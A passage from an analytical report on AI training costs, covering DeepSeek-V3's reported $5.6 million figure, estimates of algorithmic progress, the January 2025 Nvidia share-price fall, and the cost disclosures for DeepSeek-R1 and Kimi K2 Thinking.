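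Compressed attention mainly makes the model cheaper to run. Pretraining processes whole passages at once and doesn't use the stored information that this technique compresses, so it did less to lower the $5.6 million training cost than the other two techniques. It did help indirectly, because a related compression reduces memory use during training. Together with other memory savings, this let DeepSeek avoid splitting individual layers across chips, which would have required more communication between them. DeepSeek's earlier experiments also suggested that compressed attention produces a better model than the common alternatives, although Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust those results.

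### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was the obvious comparison because Meta had also disclosed its GPU-hours. Willison compared the two totals when DeepSeek published its report, and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that V3 looked like the stronger model while using about 11 times less compute.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
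|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
| Operations per chip per second | about 3.4 × 10^14 | about 3.3 × 10^14 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $62 million |

The two companies got almost the same amount of useful work from each chip, so nearly all of the elevenfold difference comes from V3's smaller number of active parameters. The extra communication between experts and the H800's slower links probably offset the gain from 8-bit arithmetic.

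The comparison also makes DeepSeek look more efficient because Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute for its level of performance. Meta used every parameter for every token. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes it as one of the models whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a great deal of compute. An 11-fold efficiency advantage over Llama 3.1 405B therefore doesn't imply an 11-fold advantage over the best closed models.

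### Amodei's calculation

Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked how much cheaper V3 should have been if costs had kept falling at their usual rate. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Sonnet was somewhat less than a year older, so an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much.

Amodei then allowed for V3 being the weaker model, which he estimated was worth a factor of two in training cost. Multiplying the two factors gives six to eight, and he used the upper end. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as Sonnet. He concluded that DeepSeek was at best on trend, and probably behind it.

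Amodei's conclusion that V3 does not beat an eightfold trend holds only if Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million. He gave Sonnet's cost only as a few tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million, Sonnet would have cost 3.6 times as much as V3, at $30 million 5.4 times as much, and at $50 million 9 times as much.

The eightfold figure also slightly favours his argument. He says in the same essay that V3 came close to US models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that time, or 4.5 to 6.3 with the allowance for quality. V3 would then be on trend if Sonnet cost $25 million to $35 million. That is well within "a few tens of millions", so the conclusion that V3 was roughly on trend still holds, but the suggestion that it fell short of the trend is weaker.

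The allowance for quality matters even more. Without it, V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than $13 million to $18 million, which it almost certainly did. Amodei considered the factor of two generous to DeepSeek and said Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. DeepSeek's own tests put V3 roughly level with Sonnet overall, slightly behind on software engineering tasks and ahead on coding competitions. Estimating how much extra training money Sonnet's advantages represent is a matter of judgement.

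Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to argue for stricter export controls. Both facts gave him reason to present V3 as ordinary, and only Anthropic can check the cost of Sonnet. Even so, he called DeepSeek's engineering innovations genuine and impressive, and revealed that his company's leading model had cost far less than many people assumed.

Comparing V3 with GPT-4 provides a rough check that doesn't depend on Anthropic. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 2.3 years before DeepSeek finished V3. If costs fell fourfold a year, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen 24-fold over that period, from an estimated $40 million to $100 million to between $1.7 million and $4.2 million. V3 cost somewhat more and was a much better model, so this comparison also puts it close to the trend or moderately ahead of it. Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek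 trailed the leading US companies in software efficiency by about six months.

### Later measurements of algorithmic progress

Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it beside two estimates of about threefold a year and notes how closely the three agree. However, one of the three comes from the falling price of using models, not from the compute needed to train them.

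Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the training rate from newer data. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. This lets them compare models that never took the same tests. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

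Here k measures how much a model improves with more compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, because Meta used the same training recipe within each family. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better algorithms therefore reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

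The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama families imply a four- or fivefold fall per year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. Across all three families, the range is from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

Ho and colleagues also left out models they knew were distilled from others. They wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final run, and a distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. This is sensible for measuring algorithmic progress, but it means the sixfold-a-year figure may understate how quickly a follower's costs fall.

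### How fast costs fall for followers

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at followers directly. Its author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, chose a series of scores on a widely used index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of the line through these models shows how fast the compute needed to catch up fell.

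The median slope from 2023 to 2025 was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's estimate, which also takes other research into account, is about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

Shah, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, raised several objections in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He first argued that the result depended largely on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that used a lot of compute relative to their ability. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that claim.

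Shah's other objections are harder to answer. The slopes range from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another, so the method is very sensitive to individual models. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, which makes newer models look better than they are. Reasoning models also need less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer. Shah nevertheless agreed that threefold a year is too low for followers. He predicted a roughly 13-fold fall for one particular score over the year to September 2026, not far from Scher's twentyfold.

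Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later survey of the research, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, for which few developers publish data.

The table applies four of these rates to V3, using a gap of seven to ten months and Amodei's twofold allowance for quality. The last column gives the cost of Sonnet at which V3 would be exactly on trend. If Sonnet cost more, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts. Because the rates measure compute, the calculation assumes that both companies paid about the same per unit of compute.

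| Yearly fall in compute | Expected saving compared with Sonnet | Sonnet cost that puts V3 on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimates) | 3.8 to 5.0 times | $21–28 million |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 4.5 to 6.3 times | $25–35 million |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 5.7 to 8.9 times | $32–50 million |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 10 to 20 times | $56–112 million |

V3's cost looks less surprising under the later measurements than under Amodei's own numbers. At sixfold a year, V3 was on trend or slightly more expensive than expected for most plausible costs of Sonnet. At the follower's rate of 16-fold, it was more expensive than expected unless Sonnet cost more than "a few tens of millions" would normally mean. The error ranges are too wide for a firmer conclusion, but DeepSeek would not have needed a unique breakthrough under any of the central estimates.

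### Why matching a model is cheaper than reaching its level first

A follower's costs fall partly because of better methods that any developer can use. Developers publish their techniques, as DeepSeek did in unusual detail, and others copy them. The Interconnects article says that its author's team at Ai2 was already taking ideas from the V3 report. A follower can use all the past year's improvements in a new training run, while the leader had to train with what it knew at the time.

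Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Epoch AI points out that V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. Progress of tenfold a year would make V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs don't differ enough to explain such a gap. Over that period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and synthetic data, much of which comes from other models. Followers can train on text generated by a leader's model, but the leader had no such model when it first reached that level.

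A follower also knows that the goal is achievable. This saves money mostly on experiments, because the follower can skip approaches that failed and worry less about wasting a large run. Interconnects expected many teams to reproduce reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 at a tenth of the cost once they knew such models were possible. These savings don't show up in the cost of a final training run, so V3's $5.576 million figure can't be used to work out how much DeepSeek gained from them.

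Finally, the first model to reach a given level is often inefficient, which makes the later fall in cost look steeper than the progress behind it. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the higher scores. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The drop reflects Anthropic already being more efficient than xAI, rather than a week of algorithmic progress, but nobody could see that difference until both models were out.

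## The stock market fall of January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell 17% and the company lost about $593 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Investors were reacting to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on V3 and released a week earlier. Press reports of the fall gave R1's training cost as about $6 million, but that figure was for V3, and DeepSeek had published it a month before.

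### The sequence of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and publishes its training cost |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, on a US market holiday |
| 22 January | AI shares rally after President Trump announces Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure |
| 26 January | DeepSeek's app becomes the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store |
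| 27 January | Nvidia closes down 17% |
| 28 January | US Google searches for "DeepSeek" peak |

Reports of Nvidia's loss in market value range from about $560 billion to $600 billion. The best-supported figure is $593 billion, from the financial data company LSEG, reported in StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*. The shares fell by $24.20 to $118.42, so a loss of $593 billion implies about 24.5 billion shares. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports a fall of 16.86%, which implies a closing price about 15 cents higher. The $600 billion figure is rounded. A loss of $560 billion would be a fall of only 16%, so that figure probably uses a price from before the close.

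The S&P 500 lost only 1.5% that day, because the damage was concentrated in companies that supply AI data centres.

| Main business | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia −17.0%, Broadcom −17.4%, Marvell −19.1% |
| Data-centre equipment | Vertiv −29.9% |
| Electricity | Vistra −28.3%, Constellation −20.8%, NRG −13.2% |
| Cloud computing and software | Oracle −13.8%, Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2% |
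| Devices and social media | Meta +1.9%, Apple +3.3% |

### Why prices moved a month late

If investors had taken in V3's cost in December, hearing it again in January should not have moved prices. But Nvidia had no comparable fall in December. Its previous record loss in market value was in September 2024 and was less than half as large as January's.

One explanation is that R1 made the $6 million seem to buy a better model. V3 was a good general model, but R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. Reporters then gave V3's cost as R1's. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that DeepSeek had developed the new model in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 reportedly cost. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, called the $6 million a "budget", although the figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek's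 research and of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

R1's price also made the low training cost more believable. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1-preview, a 27-fold difference. Outsiders couldn't audit DeepSeek's training costs, but they could check its prices, and because the weights were public, other companies could run the model and find out what it cost to serve.

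Another explanation is that most people hadn't noticed DeepSeek before. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how discussion of R1 spread there, dates the peak of mainstream attention to 27 January, a week after the release. Yue Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that US searches for DeepSeek jumped on the release date and then climbed steadily for eight days. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, observes that prices moved only after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated.

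The Stargate announcement probably made the fall larger. It had raised expectations of data-centre spending only days before, so investors had recent gains to lose. Oracle, one of Stargate's backers, lost far more than the other large software companies.

These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the timing. But the delay is evidence against the simplest account, that the training cost alone caused the fall.

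### From a training cost to a share price

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so a training cost affects the share's price only if it changes the profits investors expect. The reasoning for Nvidia is that if developers can train a strong model with far less computing, cloud companies will need fewer data centres and buy fewer chips, so Nvidia will earn less than investors had assumed.

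Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* reports that DeepSeek had called into question investors' belief that more spending led to better models, which favoured large companies and their hardware suppliers. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told reporters that a better and cheaper method could mean less demand for chips, power and large data centres.

Nvidia's share price was sensitive to such doubts because it depended heavily on growth. The shares traded at 56 times earnings, so most of their value lay in profits many years away. If investors had expected profits to grow 30% a year for five years and then cut that forecast to 25%, they would expect profits in the fifth year to be about 18% lower. Profits in every later year would be lower by the same proportion, even if growth after the fifth year matched the earlier forecast. A 17% fall in the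 share price therefore doesn't mean investors expected chip sales to collapse.

A low training cost can also hurt AI developers by making it easier for rivals to enter. Only a few companies can spend $1 billion to train a competitive model, but hundreds can spend $6 million, and the added competition should push down the price of using AI. This would reduce the profits of OpenAI and its backer Microsoft, even if total chip sales stayed the same.

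The share price movements suggest that investors worried more about demand for computing than about new competitors for AI developers. Vistra and Constellation sell electricity, so a rival chatbot would not take their customers, but both fell by more than a fifth. Their shares had risen sharply in 2024 on hopes of demand from data centres. Meta and Amazon, which buy computing on a huge scale and could save money if AI became cheaper, rose slightly. The electricity companies' losses don't show whether investors were thinking of cheaper training or cheaper use, since both would reduce the power that data centres need.

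McKenna notes that the companies whose shares had risen most on enthusiasm for AI were generally the most exposed. Some investors may also have sold because these shares looked expensive after those gains, with DeepSeek as the trigger.

### The rebound argument

Many analysts thought the fall was excessive. They argued mainly that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. This idea is known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

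Total spending on chips depends on three things:

chip spending = capability demanded × compute per unit of capability × price of compute

"Capability demanded" includes both training better models and using existing ones. Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on chips, and a new method cuts the compute needed per unit of capability to a tenth. If the price of compute stays the same, their new spending depends on how much demand for capability grows.

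| Growth in demand | New chip spending | Price elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 0 |
| 5-fold | $50 billion | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | $100 billion | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | $200 billion | 1.3 |

If AI becomes ten times cheaper, chip spending falls only if demand grows less than tenfold. That means a price elasticity below one, where elasticity is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. The bank Raymond James expected DeepSeek's methods to speed up the use of AI and ultimately raise demand for compute. Mizuho, another bank, argued that lower costs would bring AI to a larger market. Neither claim follows from efficiency alone, because many products become cheaper without people buying ten times as many.

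The history of AI supports the analysts better than the general principle does. Researchers have estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to six each year, or tenfold every 15 to 25 months. That trend had lasted for years, yet the cost of the largest training runs had still risen 2.4-fold a year, as developers used the savings to train better models.

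Two qualifications apply. Users benefit only if developers pass the savings on, as they did in this case. Zhao reports that OpenAI, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut prices in the weeks after R1's release. Demand also takes time to grow, because companies have to find uses for AI and build products around it. Chip orders could therefore fall for a year or two even if they rose in the long run, and that delay would hurt a company valued at 56 times earnings.

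The efficiency gain also applied to a smaller part of the chip budget than many investors assumed. If final training runs account for a fifth of a developer's chip spending, making them ten times cheaper cuts the total by only 18%, even if the developer spends none of the savings on more training. A larger fall in chip demand would require similar savings in experiments or in serving users.

### What the event studies found

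Economists have tried to measure R1's effect on share prices with event studies, which compare a company's actual return with the return expected from the wider market's movements. The difference is called the abnormal return, and researchers add it up over the days around the event.

In a preliminary working paper, Zhao, a finance researcher at Singapore Management University, studied companies that use generative AI. Zhao classed a company as highly exposed if it had mentioned the technology on an earnings call in 2023 or 2024. Zhao left AI providers and hardware makers out of the main sample and studied them separately. Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, examined Chinese companies that investors associate with AI.

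| Study and companies | Window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao: 733 highly exposed companies in a US sample of 3,474 | 21–28 January | +1.2%, relative to less exposed companies |
| Zhao: US AI providers and hardware makers | 21–28 January | −4.6% |
| Li: 152 Chinese AI companies | 20 January and the next ten trading days | +5.9% |
| Li: the 38 that supply only computing power | Same | +15.1% |
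| Li: the 99 that supply only applications | Same | +4.9% |

*Silicon Disruption* (Han, 2025) also found a significant negative reaction among US chipmakers, which was stronger for specialised AI companies than for larger ones.

Zhao's result suggests that investors expected some of the money lost by AI suppliers to reach their customers. The 733 exposed companies were worth about $16.7 trillion, so a 1.2% gain is roughly $200 billion, or a third of Nvidia's loss. This gain is relative to less exposed companies, so the exposed companies' total value may not have risen. The advantage lasted at least a month, so a brief burst of enthusiasm is a less likely explanation.

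Li's overall result is much weaker than it looks, because the size of the effect, and after 20 trading days even its direction, depends on which market index is used as the benchmark. With a different index, the average gain falls from 5.9% to 1.1%. After 20 trading days it is −4.2%, compared with +3.6% under the original benchmark. Li nevertheless treats the second set of results as confirmation.

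The statistical tests also count each company once for every day in the window. That turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations and makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Counting each company once reduces the test statistic for the 5.9% gain from about 15 to 4.6, which is still significant. The statistic for the 1.1% gain drops from about 3 to 0.9, which is too low to rule out chance.

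The gain among Chinese suppliers of computing power is larger. Nvidia's shares can't have fallen simply because investors lowered their estimate of global demand for computing, since that should have brought down these similar businesses too. Li argues that China still had far less computing power than it needed. Investors may also have expected a successful Chinese model to bring business to domestic suppliers.

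None of these studies isolates the effect of the cheap-training claim. Most investors learned of DeepSeek's capable reasoning model, free weights, low price and claim of cheap training in the same few days, so an event study measures their combined effect.

Zhao comes closest to separating the possible causes. The gain was larger among small, young and financially constrained companies, which fits the idea that cheaper AI helps those with little money. It was also larger among companies with a lot of research or customer data to protect, which benefit from open weights because they can run the model on their own machines. But these tests concern the cost of using a model, so they don't show whether investors cared what DeepSeek had spent on training it.

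Other news also makes R1's effect on share prices harder to isolate. Zhao's window opens on 21 January, so it includes the Stargate rally. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, warns that companies were also reporting earnings at the time, and describes the price changes without estimating R1's effect. Taboga compares them with the reaction to Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026 without a claim of cheap training. Nvidia's shares fell much less after K3's release, which fits the view that cost mattered in January 2025, although other news moved chip shares in both periods.

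### Spending after the fall

Cloud companies did not cut their spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta invested about $360 billion in 2025, according to TheStreet Pro's *Major Capital Spending Ramps Confirmed by Big Tech Holdings*. Late that year, investors expected them to spend $420 billion in 2026. AllMind's *'Magnificent 7' earnings rush reveals AI spending surge* reports that by the end of April 2026, the four companies' own plans had reached about $725 billion. These figures are for capital expenditure, which includes buildings and equipment as well as chips.

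The table combines the companies' 2026 plans with quarterly figures from CFO Dive, Fierce Network's *Cloud Q3 snapshot* and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | July–September 2025 | Growth on a year earlier | Plan for 2026, as of April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $34.9 billion | 75% | $190 billion |
| Amazon | $34.2 billion | about 60% | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet | $24.0 billion | 85% | $180–190 billion |
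| Meta | $19.4 billion | 111% | $125–145 billion |

Much of this money went to Nvidia. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. For the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres.

Nvidia's shares also recovered. The company was worth about $2.9 trillion at the close on 27 January 2025. In early October 2026 it was worth close to $6 trillion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Its market value then swung sharply for reasons unrelated to training costs. It fell by about $800 billion in the November week when chief executive Jensen Huang resigned. It rose by more than $950 billion in a single day after his reinstatement, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After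 Huang's Return* (2026).

### Was the fall a mistake?

Several analysts immediately thought the market had overreacted. The investment bank Jefferies called the reaction "largely overdone", and SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who called it a "momentous overreaction". Morningstar's *AI stock rout* reports that the firm kept its estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share because it doubted that cloud companies would pause their plans. On that estimate, Nvidia was about 10% overvalued before the fall and about 9% undervalued after it, so part of the drop would have been a reasonable correction.

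Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, also called the fall an overreaction. He was right about the outcome but gave a poor reason, that DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs rather than data centres. People did use the app on their phones, but the full R1 model ran on servers. Zhao cites estimates that even a compressed version needed $100,000 to $120,000 worth of GPUs.

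Later spending shows that the feared drop in demand didn't happen, but this alone doesn't show that investors were wrong to worry. If they saw a one-in-three chance that cheap training would halve Nvidia's future profits, and otherwise expected no change, a 17% fall in the share price would have been correct, even though profits would hold up two times out of three.

The growth in spending does not prove the rebound argument either. Taboga calls it the Jevons paradox in practice and points to OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Lower prices surely contributed to that 110-fold increase, but OpenRouter was also growing, models had become much better, and reasoning models and agents use far more tokens per task. Spending might have risen as much or more if DeepSeek had never released R1.

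The case that investors made a mistake is stronger when it concerns how they read the $6 million figure. Many mistook the cost of one final training run for the cost of developing a frontier model. They also saw a break with the past, although V3's cost was roughly on trend. The training cost was therefore a poor reason to sell Nvidia.

R1's capability and price were better reasons to reconsider. A Chinese company had come close to OpenAI's reasoning model within months and was selling access to its own model for a small fraction of the price. This threatened the profits of American AI developers, even though it turned out not to reduce demand for chips.

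S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found in March 2026 that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply, but that analysts could not yet connect the cloud companies' investment to appreciable returns. If those returns never come, the cloud companies will have overspent, but Nvidia will already have collected its revenue.

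## The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

Two later Chinese reasoning models had even lower headline training costs than V3. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, a figure for which it published a breakdown. Two months later CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had trained Kimi K2 Thinking for $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive said that figure was not official.

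### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek gave the figure in the supplement to its peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The figure covers only the training that turned V3's base model into a reasoning model, and it assumes the same price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek had used for V3.

| Stage | H800 chips and running time | GPU-hours | Cost |
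|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 512 for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

More than two thirds of the money went on R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the method. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and software checks them, for example by comparing a final result or running a piece of code. Each answer then gets a score relative to the other 15:

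score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and each earns one point, the right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. The cost depends mainly on the number and length of the answers the model writes.

During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on more readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning.

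The table omits most of the experiments. DeepSeek first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and doesn't report the hours. The table also omits DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Experiments like these can take as many GPU-hours as the run they prepare for. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a single test run in this field at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The research behind *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which looked for a training method whose results improve predictably with compute, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on newer chips, nearly three times R1's total.

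### How the press used the figure

Much of the coverage treated $294,000 as the cost of the whole model. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* called the sum a little more than pocket change. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared it with Altman's statement that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, a comparison that makes R1 look at least 340 times cheaper. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech’s massive* compared it with Amodei's forecast that a future model could cost $100 billion.

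Some reports also misstated the breakdown. Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* said that DeepSeek had trained R1 for $294,000 in 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost only about $82,000. The rest of the $294,000 paid for R1-Zero and the fine-tuning examples.

Other outlets caught the main omission, the cost of the base model, V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put that cost at about $6 million, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure excluded V3. AllMind's *Sorry, but DeepSeek didn’t really train its flagship model for $294,000* added V3's $5.58 million to get a total of about $5.87 million, 20 times the headline figure. The additional training for R1 was therefore only 5% of the combined GPU-hours.

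Altman's $100 million is 17 times R1's cost when V3 is included, down from 340 times without it. Even the lower ratio doesn't account for more than two years of algorithmic progress. In a more recent comparison from AllMind, V3 and R1 together took 2.9 million GPU-hours, and Meta's Llama 4 models took between 2.4 million and 5 million.

OpenAI's equivalent of the $294,000 would be the amount it spent turning one of its base models into o1, but it has not published that figure.

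### Epoch AI's estimate from January 2025

R1 offers a rare chance to check an outside cost estimate against the developer's own figure. In January 2025, Epoch AI used DeepSeek's published method to estimate that the training added to V3 had cost about $1 million. That was 3.4 times the cost DeepSeek disclosed eight months later.

Epoch AI began with R1-Zero. It assumed 8,000 rounds of training, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question. From a chart in DeepSeek's paper, it judged that an answer averaged about 4,000 tokens. Together these assumptions give about 2.1 trillion tokens. For each one, it allowed 8 operations per active parameter instead of the usual 6, because V3's compressed attention needs extra arithmetic when the model writes:

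2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would take about 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1 million if the chips ran as fast as they had in pretraining. If the reinforcement learning for R1 itself cost the same, the total would double to $2 million. But Epoch AI thought it might have overestimated the number of questions per round, so it kept $1 million as its estimate for the total.

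Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero cost $1 million to train, five times the true cost. The second stage, which produced R1, can't account for this gap because the R1-Zero estimate excludes it, and it took only 40% as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero. The number of answers used in the estimate was a much larger source of error.

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of writing answers | 8,000 | 650 |
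| Questions per round | 1,024 | 512 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Average answer length | about 4,000 tokens | not given; limit of 32,768, later 65,536 |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

Most of this error comes from how Epoch AI counted rounds of answer generation. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model once per batch, so its 10,400 updates required only 650 rounds. Epoch AI had assumed one round per update, following an earlier DeepSeek paper.

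Correcting only the number of answers would have made the estimate worse. The estimated cost of R1-Zero would have dropped from $1 million to about $10,000, a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI had assumed about 100 times too many answers, but a second error largely offset the first. It had assumed that each answer took about 3.5 seconds of a chip's time, while DeepSeek's figures imply about 69 seconds.

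Longer answers explain part of the difference in chip time. DeepSeek doubled the length limit after 8,200 updates, and answers then became much longer. Even if answers had averaged 4,000 tokens until then and every later answer had reached the new limit, the overall average would have been only about 17,000 tokens, four times Epoch AI's figure. Longer answers need more arithmetic per token, but the chips probably also ran far more slowly than in pretraining.

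A likely reason is that the chips spent much of their time partly idle, having finished their own answers and waiting for the longest ones to be done. Each round took 18 minutes on average. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to users, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes to generate, and one of 65,536 tokens takes 22. DeepSeek says it used a faster generation technique to shorten this wait.

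Zhao and colleagues confirm that DeepSeek's H800s are the faster SXM version, which favours the lower estimate of 17% for V3's pretraining utilisation. R1-Zero's utilisation was roughly 1% to 4%, depending on the length of the answers. Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistic. R1-Zero's rates fit the 1% to 10% range in Denain and Wu's appendix better than the 5% to 20% range in their main text.

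As with V3, such low utilisation makes it unlikely that DeepSeek hid many GPU-hours, and hidden hours would hardly affect the overall cost. If the reinforcement learning had cost three times the reported amount, R1 and V3 together would have cost about $6.5 million instead of $5.9 million.

Epoch AI was right that this stage cost much less than pretraining, and its estimate was closer than many estimates for closed models. But its errors offset each other, so the same method could be much further off for another reasoning model. Epoch AI checked the result by pricing the same 2.1 trillion tokens at the rates DeepSeek charged users, which gave $600,000 to $2.2 million. Because the check used the same token count, it could not reveal that the count was wrong.

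### Where the $4.6 million came from

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model built on its earlier Kimi K2, on 6 November 2025. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* traces the $4.6 million cost figure to CNBC, which cited a source familiar with the matter. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) reports that Moonshot did not comment on the cost.

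On 11 November, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered a question on Reddit about the $4.6 million figure. He said that it "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). He didn't give another figure or say that $4.6 million was wrong for the final run.

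An article from United Nations University nevertheless used the number to argue that the "compute moat", the advantage of having more computing power than rivals, was disappearing.

The reports disagree about which model the training cost covers. The Decoder describes it as the cost of training Kimi K2, while The Star and Lv apply it to K2 Thinking. For R1, the same ambiguity made a twentyfold difference to the cost.

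### Checking the $4.6 million

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives enough information to estimate the cost of pretraining. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

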